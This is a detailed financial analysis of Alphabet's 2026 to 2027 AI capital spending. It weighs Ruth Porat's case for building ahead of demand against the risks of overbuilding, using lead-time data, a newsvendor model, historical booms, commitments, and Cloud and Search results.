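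Jefferies was more concerned about the move from the cloud to companies' own servers, which it had already noted in June. Its September report cited research by Stanford University and Together AI that found small language models were catching up with large ones while using 50% to 85% less energy and computing. Many small models can run on a company's own servers. Banks already have a reason to prefer this, because it keeps their data in-house.

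## Does capacity have to be built before the demand arrives?

Porat also argued that capacity has to be built before it is needed. "You must invest for long-term growth," she said at the summit, according to Lake. "By the time you need it, it's too late." Unlike her reply to Wood, which rested on customers who were already waiting, this argument rests on customers Alphabet expects to have later, and nobody can verify that demand yet.

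Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right. If Alphabet's shortage ended tomorrow, building early could still make sense if demand was going to grow again. The shortage could also last another year and the capacity ordered for 2029 still be far more than is needed.

Taken strictly, Porat's remark means only that if the demand comes, Alphabet must already have built for it. It gives no reason to think the demand will come. To defend the spending, Porat also needs a demand forecast and a reason to believe that too little capacity would cost Alphabet more than too much.

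### How long building takes

Porat's point about the delays is well supported. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) compares how long it takes to build a data centre with how long it takes to build the grid that supplies it. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives a figure for new power plants. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), covers the equipment.

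| What a company needs | Time to get it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-end memory for AI chips | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| The data centre itself | 1–3 years | Mercer |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A new US power project, from grid request to operation | 5 years (median for 2025) | Osmonbekov |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years | Mercer |

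The five-year median wait is for projects that generate power, not data centres. But a data centre in a region short of electricity may have to wait for such a project, and companies typically ask for power within two years. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the schedule their developers hope for.

Some developers try to avoid the queue by burning gas on site, but this is often no quicker because turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. A site that relies on its own gas power also needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its load, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In the same April 2026 analysis, the IEA expected high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027.

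Alphabet's executives describe the same delays. Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that how far the company could close its gap in 2026 was "a function of what we have done in the prior years". A month later, Ashkenazi told investors that there is a limit to what a company can add in a single year.

Long lead times make early building necessary, but they also make it riskier, because the company has to forecast demand further ahead. Even one year can be hard to forecast. Alphabet expected capex of around $75 billion in 2025 and spent $91 billion, over a fifth more. In Alphabet's transcript, Ashkenazi attributed the difference partly to faster construction, which can bring spending forward, and partly to higher demand than the company had anticipated. This supports Porat's case, since Alphabet's recent forecast was too low, but it doesn't show whether its forecast for 2029 will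 be too low or too high.

### What Google's history supports

In *The New Rules of AI*, a May 2026 interview with Fast Company, Porat cited Google's history as evidence, going back further than its "AI first" motto of 2016. Google created the research group Google Brain in 2011, bought DeepMind in 2014 and has worked on its TPU chips for more than a decade, launching the first in 2015. When ChatGPT's success made Google look slow, it already had its own chips and two leading research groups, which it then merged.

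This is good evidence for investing early in research and chip design, but weaker evidence for spending $200 billion in a year. The early spending was so much smaller that few investors would have noticed if the first TPU had failed. Her interviewer, Brendan Vaughan, estimated that Alphabet's entire capex was only about $30 billion as late as 2022.

It is also a success chosen with hindsight. Alphabet's Other Bets are long-term investments too, and Alphabet reported that they lost $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Google was also late with a popular chatbot but recovered, so a company that starts late can sometimes catch up. Porat would probably answer, fairly, that Google recovered only because it had already done the slow work on chips and research.

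In the same interview, Porat explained why underbuilding worries her more than overbuilding. A company "cannot miss platform shifts", she said, and missing this one would be "the error that we cannot make". She warned that a company that insists too early on knowing exactly where its return will come from may get a quick win but miss something more important. She has a point, since nobody in 2015 could have calculated what TPUs would be worth today. But if a company never has to show where its return will come from, almost any amount of spending looks justified. Porat herself said that growth in spending on this scale should bring "a certain level of anxiety and humility".

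### How much to build when demand is uncertain

Even if missing the shift is the worse mistake, it doesn't follow that Alphabet should build as much as it can. Operations researchers' standard rule for this problem is the newsvendor model, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Let Cu be the profit a company loses on each unit of demand it can't meet, and Co the loss on each unit of capacity that stands idle. Suppose the company is thinking of adding one more unit, and *p* is the probability that what it already has will be enough. The extra unit then stands idle with probability *p* and finds a customer with probability 1 − *p*. Adding it makes sense as long as the expected gain, (1 − *p*) × Cu, is larger than the expected loss, *p* × Co. The company should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

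*p* = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If Cu is 3 and Co is 1, *p* is 3/4. The company should build to the 75th percentile of its forecast, which is enough to meet demand in three cases out of four, with some capacity left over in those three. A company can therefore build the right amount and still have idle machines most of the time, so a half-empty data centre doesn't prove that building it was a mistake.

The answer changes quickly as idle capacity becomes more expensive. In the table, Cu stays at 3 and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 megawatts of computing.

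| Loss per idle unit (Co) | Percentile to build to | Capacity to build, MW | Average idle, MW | Average unmet demand, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75th | 175 | 28 | 3 |
| 2 | 60th | 160 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 50th | 150 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 25th | 125 | 3 | 28 |

Much of the disagreement between Porat and Wood can be restated in terms of these two numbers. Porat thinks Cu is very high, because a customer Alphabet turns away may build its business on a rival's cloud and never return. If Wood is right about Chinese models, falling prices will lower Cu by shrinking the profit on each unit, and raise Co by making an idle chip harder to rent out later.

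The current shortage has already cost Alphabet some Cloud revenue. But Cu may be lower than Porat implies, because Alphabet can sometimes keep a customer by renting machines from other companies, and then it loses only the extra rent. If renting cuts Cu from 3 to 1 while Co is still 1, the company in the table should build 150 megawatts instead of 175. Renting helps less when the whole industry is short of capacity.

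The rule also assumes the forecast is right. If a company expects demand of 200 to 300 megawatts when the true range is 100 to 200, following the rule will leave it with at least 75 megawatts idle.

### When rivals build for the same customers

The main objection to Porat's second argument is that Alphabet's rivals face the same delays and can argue the same thing. If four companies each build for the 40% of the market they hope to win, they will together build 60% too much, even if each company's decision is reasonable.

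Suppose everyone knows that the market will be exactly 100 units. Four companies will end up with shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40, but none knows which it will get, and each is equally likely to get any of them. With Cu at 3 and Co at 1, each company should build enough for three cases out of four, which is 30 units. Together they build 120, so a sixth of what they built isn't needed, even though every company forecast the market correctly and followed the rule.

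The company that wins 40 units' worth of customers will have to turn some away, and they will probably go to a rival with spare capacity. That still leaves 20 units idle. The owners of those units will then cut prices to fill them, and customers of the busy data centres will ask for the same discount. The simple rule leaves out this effect on prices. An idle Amazon data centre can cost Alphabet money, and Amazon has no reason to count that cost when it decides how much to build.

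In Texas, such hopes add up to almost nine times the record peak load of Oncor, the Dallas utility. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that data-centre developers had asked Oncor for 293 gigawatts of power by the end of September. Oncor's record peak is 33.3 gigawatts.

Most of that demand will never exist, because asking for power is much cheaper than building, and a developer can ask in several places for one data centre. Oncor put forward only 45 gigawatts of large-customer requests for a stricter state process, under which Texas will audit developers' claims in December. That is still more than Oncor's peak demand, and only 10 gigawatts of it was already receiving power.

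Physical shortages also limit overbuilding. Large technology companies' capex was on course to rise by about 75% in 2026, yet the IEA's central forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed since last year. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) adds that local opposition and shortages of skilled labour threaten even big technology companies' projects. Makers of transformers, turbines and memory have been cautious about building new factories.

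The delays that support Porat's argument also weaken the objection to it, at least for now. I wouldn't rely on this for long, because delayed projects often still open. If transformers and memory become plentiful in 2028, the operators of data centres planned for different years could all start looking for customers at about the same time.

### Railways and fibre

British investors had a similar experience in the 1840s, when promoters often planned competing lines between the same towns. Companies abandoned about a third of the railways Parliament approved from 1844 to 1846, but they still built over 6,000 miles of them, well over half the length of today's network. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Passenger journeys more than doubled during the 1850s, but investors who had bought at the peak had paid far too much for their shares.

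The fibre boom of the late 1990s began with a mistaken claim, repeated by telecoms companies, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second. A company that used the first rate to plan its network three years ahead would have built far too much capacity, even though traffic was growing fast.

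The research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use by 2002. Telecoms shares had by then lost roughly $2 trillion. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt that January with debts of $12.4 billion, and the Singaporean company ST Telemedia later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. The network remained useful, and in 2011 a rival, Level 3, bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt.

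Porat's remark was true of the railway and fibre booms, since nobody could have travelled by rail or streamed video over networks that didn't exist. But many of the investors who built early still lost their money. Demand today is better documented than it was in the fibre boom, since AI companies can count the tokens they process and many existing chips are busy. The danger is in capacity that hasn't been built yet. Pichai said in February that the AI buildout was moving "10 times faster" than earlier industrial revolutions, Fortune reported. If so, companies have to order much of the next round of equipment before they know what the last round will earn.

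A surplus of AI chips is also worse to own than a surplus of track or fibre, because well-maintained track and buried glass fibre can last for decades. At 2.7% use, with traffic doubling every year, the unused fibre would have taken a little over five years to fill. The glut lasted longer because better equipment let each strand carry far more. Fibre could sit unused that long, but an AI chip left idle for five years would have missed most of its useful life.

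Efficiency gains could prolong a glut in AI too. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. So far, new uses have more than offset this. Video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, and electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025.

Because chips have short lives, old ones would go out of use within several years if companies stopped buying new ones. The surplus would then shrink, and prices could recover sooner than they did for fibre. A recovery would help whoever bought the next generation of chips, but not the investors who had paid for the old ones.

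### Ordering the chips last

Alphabet doesn't have to commit all the money at once. Land, power and buildings take longest to arrange but lose value slowly, while servers arrive sooner and lose value fastest. In the rule's terms, Co is low for a site with a grid connection and high for the chips inside it. A company can therefore secure more sites than it expects to need and order the chips when it has a better idea of demand.

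Suppose each unit of capacity costs $10 million, including $6 million for servers, which is about the share of Alphabet's 2025 infrastructure spending that went to servers. Demand in three years will be either 100 or 200 units. If the company buys everything for 200 now and demand is only 100, it has $1 billion of idle assets. If it prepares all the sites but holds back half the servers, it has only $400 million idle, and it may be able to use those sites later. It can still serve 200 units if the remaining servers arrive in time.

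The IEA notes that data centre operators add servers gradually and often begin with a larger grid connection than they need. Alphabet gained more control over its power supply in March 2026, when it completed its purchase of Intersect, which develops energy projects and data centres. That month, Ashkenazi said she wants chips to arrive as each building is finished, so that neither sits idle.

Utilities increasingly ask developers for money in advance to secure power, because they don't want to pay for new power plants and lines for a data centre that never opens. Waiting to buy chips is also risky while memory is scarce, since a company that orders late may get none. If every company responds by ordering early, the queue grows and waiting becomes even riskier.

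Alphabet's quarterly filing of 28 October lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that haven't started yet (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The purchases include chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and the commitments extend past 2031. The more of that money is for chips Alphabet can't cancel or postpone, the less it can gain by waiting to see how demand develops.

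## How much does Alphabet plan to spend in 2026 and 2027?

Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capex in 2026, more than twice what it spent in 2025. It has raised that forecast twice since the start of the year. It says capex will be significantly higher in 2027 but hasn't given a number.

| When | Capex, $ billion | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 91.4 | In line with its expectation |
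| February guidance for 2026 | 175–185 | Computing for DeepMind, Google's own services and Cloud customers, plus investment in Other Bets |
| April guidance | 180–190 | Now includes investment related to the purchase of Intersect |
| July guidance | 195–205 | Demand for AI still exceeds the computing available |
| October guidance | 195–205 | No change |

In Alphabet's transcript, Ashkenazi attributes the April increase entirely to the purchase of Intersect, so it isn't much evidence about demand. The July increase was three times as large and surprised analysts, who had expected $187.8 billion on average. Kataria reports that they then raised their forecasts for the year by 7.5%, which works out at about $202 billion. Management told them it would keep investing aggressively as long as projects met its return thresholds.

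Outsiders can't check those thresholds. In February, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether Alphabet was aiming for a particular level of operating income or free cash flow. Ashkenazi responded by describing how the company sets its budget, according to Alphabet's transcript. It gathers investment requests from its own teams and from customers, and estimates what each could earn in the short and long term. It then sets a total for the year and divides it up, taking its cash flow and balance sheet into account. This is a sensible way to budget, but Ashkenazi named no figure that would make Alphabet stop spending.

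### The jump needed in the fourth quarter

Alphabet's spending has risen each quarter. The last row of the table shows how much it must spend between October and December to meet its plan.

| Quarter | Capex, $ billion | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 24.0 | | +83% |
| Q4 2025 | 27.9 | +16% | +95% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.7 | +28% | +107% |
| Q2 2026 | 44.9 | +26% | +100% |
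| Q3 2026 | 51.4 | +14% | +114% |
| Q4 2026, needed | 63–73 | +23% to +42% | +126% to +162% |

The quarterly figures come from Alphabet's earnings presentation, as reported by Rijo. Capex for the first three quarters of 2026 totals $132 billion, so Alphabet would need to spend $63 billion in the fourth to reach the bottom of the range and $73 billion to reach the top. If capex grew at the same rate as in the third quarter, Alphabet would spend about $59 billion in the fourth and $191 billion for the year, $4 billion below the range.

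Alphabet could report less spending than planned without changing its plans. Ashkenazi warned in February that component supply, component prices and the timing of payments could change the reported figure. If a supplier delivers late and Alphabet pays in January, the money counts towards 2027. Suppose the company plans to spend $200 billion in one year and $280 billion in the next, an increase of 40%. If $10 billion of payments move into the second year, the totals become $190 billion and $290 billion, and the increase becomes 53%, even though Alphabet has bought the same equipment.

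### What "significantly" could mean in 2027

Porat said on 12 October that spending would rise significantly in 2027, which investors had known since the spring. "We expect our 2027 CapEx to significantly increase compared to 2026," Ashkenazi said on a call in April. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked on the same call how spending would keep up with the company's growing backlog, and Ashkenazi promised a figure on a future earnings call. Management repeated in July that capex would increase in 2027.

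Alphabet gave no figure for 2027 in its October results either. Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) reports that the company kept its 2026 range and again expected a significant increase in 2027. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) adds that Ashkenazi promised more details on capex "in the fourth quarter". She probably meant the fourth-quarter results call, since Alphabet announced its 2026 range on the equivalent call on 4 February. FN2's *Alphabet Inc. earnings overview* lists the next results for 3 February 2027.

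Until then, the fourth quarter gives a rough idea of 2027 spending. If Alphabet spends $63 billion to $73 billion that quarter and continues at the same rate, it will spend $252 billion to $292 billion in 2027, which is 29% to 43% more than in 2026. To keep 2027 level with 2026, Alphabet would have to cut spending roughly 25% from its fourth-quarter rate.

The next table starts from fourth-quarter spending of $68 billion, the middle of the range, and shows what spending would be at different growth rates.

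| Change in capex each quarter of 2027 | Total for 2027, $ billion | Compared with $200 billion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 211 | +5% |
| 0% | 272 | +36% |
| +4% | 300 | +50% |
| +14% | 382 | +91% |

In the top row, Alphabet cuts its spending every quarter, to about $45 billion in the last quarter of 2027, but the total for the year still rises. In the row below, quarterly spending stays flat, and the annual total rises by what most people would accept as a significant increase. Porat and Ashkenazi's promise could therefore hold even if quarterly spending peaks around the end of 2026. Wood's turning point would show up in the quarterly figures before it showed up in the annual total.

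Gerut writes in Fortune that Alphabet confirmed its forecast for 2026, and she gives expected capex of $200 billion for that year and $300 billion for 2027. The $300 billion isn't company guidance, and she doesn't say whose estimate it is. It most likely comes from analysts, since Alphabet had said only that capex would rise "significantly" in 2027. As the table shows, Alphabet would need to increase its spending by only about 4% a quarter to reach $300 billion, compared with 14% to 28% a quarter over the past year. The increase in 2027 would be $100 billion, slightly less than the increase in 2026.

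### Alphabet's rivals

The $993 billion that Wood cited for the four largest hyperscalers in 2027 is also a consensus forecast by analysts. If Alphabet spends $300 billion of it, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would together spend about $690 billion, roughly 30% more than analysts expected from them for 2026. Alphabet's spending would rise by 50%. The comparison is rough because the estimates date from different months.

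Meta is still increasing its spending. It spent $33.9 billion in the third quarter, about two thirds as much as Alphabet, and raised the top of its spending range for 2026 to $145 billion, according to Eastmoney. Oracle sounded more cautious when it told investors on 28 October, the day Alphabet published its results, that it expected its capex to peak within the next few years. Oracle's capex could still grow considerably in 2027, but Alphabet has not indicated when its own spending might level off.

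### What the money buys

About 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in 2025 went to servers and 40% to data centres and networking equipment. The company plans the same split for 2026. On a budget of $200 billion, that means about $120 billion for servers and $80 billion for the rest.

Servers matter most to the argument about returns because they lose their value soonest. If they last six years, $120 billion worth of them will add $20 billion a year to depreciation, nearly as much as Alphabet's entire depreciation charge of $21.1 billion in 2025. The remaining 40% includes buildings that could still be useful in the 2040s, but also networking equipment, so not all of it is a long-lived investment that Alphabet could reuse with newer chips.

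Eastmoney reports that the book value of Alphabet's property and equipment (cost minus depreciation so far) rose from $246.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $372.8 billion at the end of September. More than a third of that value had therefore been on the company's books for nine months or less. Google Cloud's third-quarter earnings came mostly from older equipment, so there is little evidence yet on whether the purchases Wood worries about will earn a good return.

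Higher capex doesn't always mean more computing. A 10% rise in server prices would have added about $11 billion to the April plan without adding any machines. Management attributed July's $15 billion increase to demand, but Pichai acknowledged on the same day that input costs had risen, so higher prices may account for part of the increase.

Pichai said in February that Alphabet had cut the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% per unit over 2025, through better models, more efficient systems and fuller use of its machines. The same money therefore pays for about four and a half times as many answers. Alphabet could in principle have used the saving to spend less, but demand grew and it chose to spend more.

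Some of Alphabet's AI spending doesn't appear in capex. TPU systems that Alphabet builds for sale count as inventory until customers take delivery. Computing capacity that it rents from other companies to relieve its shortage is an operating expense. Leased data centres mostly stay out of capex too, because the landlord pays for the building and Alphabet pays rent.

Alphabet may be leasing more than it used to. In February Ashkenazi told analysts that the company built most of its data centres itself and leased from others "on occasion". By the end of September it had signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that hadn't yet started.

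### The $1.08 trillion of commitments

Those leases are part of a much larger set of commitments in Alphabet's third-quarter filing. Rijo's article on the filing gives the total as $1.08 trillion in its subheading and describes three main kinds of commitment.

| Commitment at 30 September 2026 | $ billion | When Alphabet has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights | 924.4 | As suppliers deliver |
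| Data-centre and energy leases not yet started | 130.5 | Over the term of each lease, once it starts |
| Backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment | 98.5 | Only if another company fails to pay |

These figures don't add up to $1.08 trillion. Purchases and leases come to $1.055 trillion, and adding the guarantees brings the sum to $1.153 trillion, so the $1.08 trillion total must include something else or leave something out. The separate figures are safer to use, particularly because a guarantee is a different kind of promise from an order for chips.

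The commitments extend past 2031. If Alphabet paid for its purchases in equal instalments until the end of that year, it would spend about $176 billion a year. The actual payments will probably be uneven, with more spending on chips and servers in the early years and electricity contracts running for longer. We also can't treat the $924.4 billion as a capex forecast, because electricity and video rights are running costs, and some of the chips may go into TPU systems that Alphabet sells.

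Still, the commitments limit how far Alphabet could cut its spending in 2027. A company can change its own budget, but cancelling a signed contract requires the supplier's agreement, which it may have to pay for. Suppliers are most likely to agree when other customers are waiting for the same chips. They would be much less willing if demand for AI computing fell, which is when Alphabet would most want to cancel.

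Leasing spares Alphabet the upfront cost of building. It usually pays nothing until the landlord hands over the site, and it may be able to cancel if the landlord is very late. Once the lease begins, Alphabet owes the rent whether or not it has customers for the computing inside.

Alphabet would have to pay under the guarantees only if another company failed to meet its obligations. Rijo explains that Google has agreed to cover the bills if tenants in certain data centres owned by other companies stop paying. Guarantees on this scale are recent. According to edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, at the end of 2025 Alphabet had guaranteed up to $5.7 billion to help suppliers buy equipment for power that it planned to purchase. Those agreements were due to end by August 2026, and Alphabet might have received some assets if it had to pay. The September figure is 17 times as high, although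 the two may not cover the same kinds of agreement.

At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to spend $924.4 billion on purchases, far more than the $567.7 billion backlog of commitments from its cloud customers. Search, YouTube and DeepMind will use much of what Alphabet has ordered, and advertising will help pay for it, so the difference isn't a shortfall in the company's finances.

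## What has Alphabet's spending earned so far?

The best evidence that Alphabet's spending pays is the growth in Google Cloud's profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloud earned an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gives the figures for a year earlier.

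| Google Cloud | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 15.2 | 24.8 | 30.7 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 34% | 82% | 103% |
| Operating profit, $ billion | 3.6 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| Operating margin | 23.7% | 35.6% | 36.2% |

Cloud's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation, rose by more than 12 percentage points in a year, even though Alphabet was opening new data centres and renting expensive capacity from others. Cloud made about 48 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue over the year, and about 39 cents between the second and third quarters. New business is therefore still very profitable, though less so than before.

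Alphabet's net income fell 24% over the same year, mostly because of its investments in other businesses rather than the spending. It recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on shares it owns, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier.

### Comparing the profit with the spending

Cloud's quarterly operating profit was about $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of $30 billion at a yearly rate. Alphabet's capex over the four quarters to September was about $160 billion. Dividing $30 billion by $160 billion gives 19%, which would be an excellent return if the two figures were comparable.

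Cloud's profit doesn't measure the return on the $160 billion. Ashkenazi expected only about half of this year's AI computing to go to Cloud, and some of the money paid for equipment that isn't running yet. Cloud's profit also comes partly from older machines and from office and security software that needs relatively few new chips.

The next table compares the same $30 billion profit gain with different amounts of spending. "Half" is a rough guess at Cloud's share, based on Ashkenazi's remark.

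| Capex counted | $ billion | Profit gain as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| All capex, October 2025 to September 2026 | 160 | 19% |
| Half of it | 80 | 38% |
| All capex in the previous four quarters | 78 | 39% |
| Half of that | 39 | 77% |

A measure that can be 19% or 77% isn't useful as a rate of return. The higher figures also leave out a large cost, because Cloud sells access to Gemini without paying for all the research behind it.

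Comparing Alphabet's total profit with its total capex avoids this problem. Operating profit rose from $31.2 billion to $40.6 billion, but a $3.5 billion European fine had reduced the 2025 figure. Rijo reports that the latest quarterly filing also includes a $1.0 billion charge for two newer fines. Excluding the 2025 fine, operating profit rose by $5.9 billion. Excluding the new charge as well, it rose by $6.9 billion if that charge fell entirely in the third quarter. Either way, Alphabet's total profit rose by less than Cloud's.

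Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, also earned more than it did a year earlier. Losses at Other Bets and Alphabet's central costs, which include developing its general AI models, together reduced profit by about $9.7 billion in the quarter, up from $5.9 billion.

On this wider measure, the yearly gain is 15% to 17% of the past year's capex. That is still a good result when the assets bought are only partly in use. This percentage isn't a rate of return either, because advertising would probably have grown somewhat without the new data centres, and a return depends on how many years the extra profit lasts.

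### Depreciation still to come

In the third quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex, while depreciation reduced its profit by only $8.4 billion. The difference is mostly due to timing, because much of that depreciation was on equipment bought in years when Alphabet spent far less. If the company spent $51.4 billion every quarter for a few decades, the two figures would become about equal.

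Subtracting the whole $51.4 billion at once, instead of depreciation, would turn the quarter's operating profit into a loss of about $2.4 billion. That would be misleading too, since the machines should earn money for years. Alphabet's estimate of how many years is partly a matter of judgement. In January 2023 it raised the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, and of some network equipment from five years to six. This accounting change reduced its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion.

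Alphabet spent around two thirds of its third-quarter capex on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). The company depreciates buildings over seven to 25 years.

The table applies The Register's split to the whole $160 billion and uses a 20-year life for the data centres. Its last column shows how much the assets would have to earn each year, after running costs, to repay the money with an 8% annual return.

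| Life of servers and networking | Yearly depreciation, $ billion | Needed each year for an 8% return, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 20 | 28 |
| 5 years | 24 | 32 |
| 4 years | 29 | 38 |
| 3 years | 38 | 47 |

Cloud's extra profit of $30 billion a year is already enough for the top row, even if all of Alphabet's spending is counted against Cloud. The true comparison is slightly more favourable, because the $30 billion is after depreciation and the figures in the last column are before it. Alphabet's total depreciation has risen by about $11 billion a year, so Cloud's gain before depreciation could be as much as $41 billion. That would be enough for a four-year life but not a three-year one.

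This is probably the strongest evidence in the accounts for Porat's side. But it supports her only if the extra profit lasts as long as the equipment, and Wood's whole argument is that it won't. Some of the profit also comes from AI labs that may not be able to keep paying.

Shortening the assumed life of these purchases from six years to four would add about $9 billion a year to depreciation. If half of that were charged to Cloud, Cloud's current profit of about $44 billion a year would fall by a tenth. The change would not reduce Alphabet's cash unless the chips actually stopped earning money after four years.

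Alphabet's depreciation, now running at $33.5 billion a year, could more than double by 2028. On a full 2026 budget of $200 billion, the same method gives $26 billion of yearly depreciation with a six-year life and $37 billion with a four-year life, though some of this is already in the current figure. If capex reached $300 billion in 2027, that year's purchases would add another $38 billion a year, even with a six-year life. With charges that high, Cloud will need much more revenue just to keep its present margin.

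### Cloud services and TPU systems

Some of Cloud's new revenue may not recur, because customers who buy complete TPU systems pay for the hardware once, while those who rent TPUs in Google's data centres keep paying for as long as they use them. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Google first delivered systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter.

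Sales of TPU systems made little difference at first. In a blog post, the investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes Ashkenazi as saying that second-quarter growth "accelerated meaningfully even after excluding the impact of TPU system sales" (Tunguz (2026)).

Sales of TPU systems were larger by the third quarter. Alphabet's release called them "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth", Rijo reports, but gave no amount. Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told analysts that growth without the systems was "very, very strong", according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that in September he claimed Google's chip business was twice as large as a cloud rival's, which doesn't give a dollar figure either.

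Readers can still work out what different amounts would mean. Cloud had no such sales in the third quarter of 2025, so every dollar of them counts as growth.

| TPU system sales in Q3 2026, $ billion (invented) | Growth in the rest of Cloud | Share of Cloud's growth due to TPU systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 19% |
| 5 | 70% | 32% |

If one-time system sales were about $3.1 billion, the rest of Cloud would have grown 82%, the same as Cloud's total growth in the second quarter. If they were any higher, they would explain the whole acceleration to 103%. Kurian's "very, very strong" is compatible with this, since it could also describe growth of 70%. But even if the systems brought in $5 billion, recurring services would account for more than two thirds of the growth.

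Kurian also said that customers who were using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 had since more than quadrupled their spending. This is good evidence of recurring demand, because those customers have had a year to decide whether the product is worth paying for.

His token figures are less informative. About 75 customers had each used at least 10 trillion tokens in the past year. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 10 trillion would cost $10 million, so all 75 customers could reach that threshold by spending a total of $750 million. Cloud takes in that much in a little over two days. Kurian says tokens matter beyond this revenue because customers who build AI agents also buy ordinary computing, storage and databases to run them.

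TPU systems also complicate the comparison between profit and capex, because Alphabet builds them as inventory and their profit isn't a return on its data centres. If Alphabet sold $3 billion worth at a 40% margin, they would account for $1.2 billion of Cloud's $7.5 billion profit gain. Excluding them would reduce the yearly gain from $30 billion to about $25 billion, which is too little for the top row of the depreciation table unless some of the added depreciation is added back.

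Rijo found a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI in Alphabet's backlog. Google owns a minority stake in Crux, which will offer TPU systems to customers. The contract is only 3% of the backlog, but it is weaker evidence of outside demand than an order from a company with no ties to Google.

### Search and its AI answers

Alphabet's shares fell nearly 12% the day after it reported record growth at Google Cloud. Portfolio manager David Wagner, quoted by Gerut, wrote that Cloud had done its job but "the problem is everything else". He meant mainly Search, whose revenue grew 12% to $63.4 billion, after growing 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first.

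Search matters to the return on Alphabet's spending because some of the new computing goes to AI Mode, a version of Search that answers questions in conversation. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users by July and was increasing the total number of searches. He added that each AI Mode answer cost less to produce than at any time since launch. In October he said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

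On the October call, an analyst asked why revenue was growing more slowly when searches were growing faster. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, replied that currency movements were the largest reason for the slowdown since the second quarter (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*). He also mentioned the end of an EU customs exemption for cheap parcels, which had hurt Asian retailers that advertise on Google, and the end of a boost from the football World Cup. His remaining reason was "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", meaning that a search there earns less than an ordinary one.

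The Register and Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, both reported only the last reason and presented AI Mode as the cause of the slowdown, which is more than Schindler conceded. But AI Mode may affect growth for longer than the other reasons. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that all but one of Google's explanations are temporary, and that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue.

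Alphabet's quarterly filing gives this view some support. Paid clicks on Search and Google's other properties rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months, which implies growth of about 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price per click rose 4% in both the third quarter and the first nine months. So the slowdown was in the number of clicks, which exchange rates don't directly affect. Currency could still have been the biggest single drag on revenue, but only if higher click prices in advertisers' own currencies hid its effect.

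By contrast, Landymore, drawing on a New York Times report, writes that AI answers push ads down the page and give people less reason to click, so advertisers go elsewhere. One marketer cut a client's monthly spending on Google search ads from $2,000 to $500. That is a single client, and Google's total search revenue is still growing.

Landymore also notes that Search fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. The main cause was Cloud's growth. Search made up 65% of Alphabet's revenue outside Cloud in both years.

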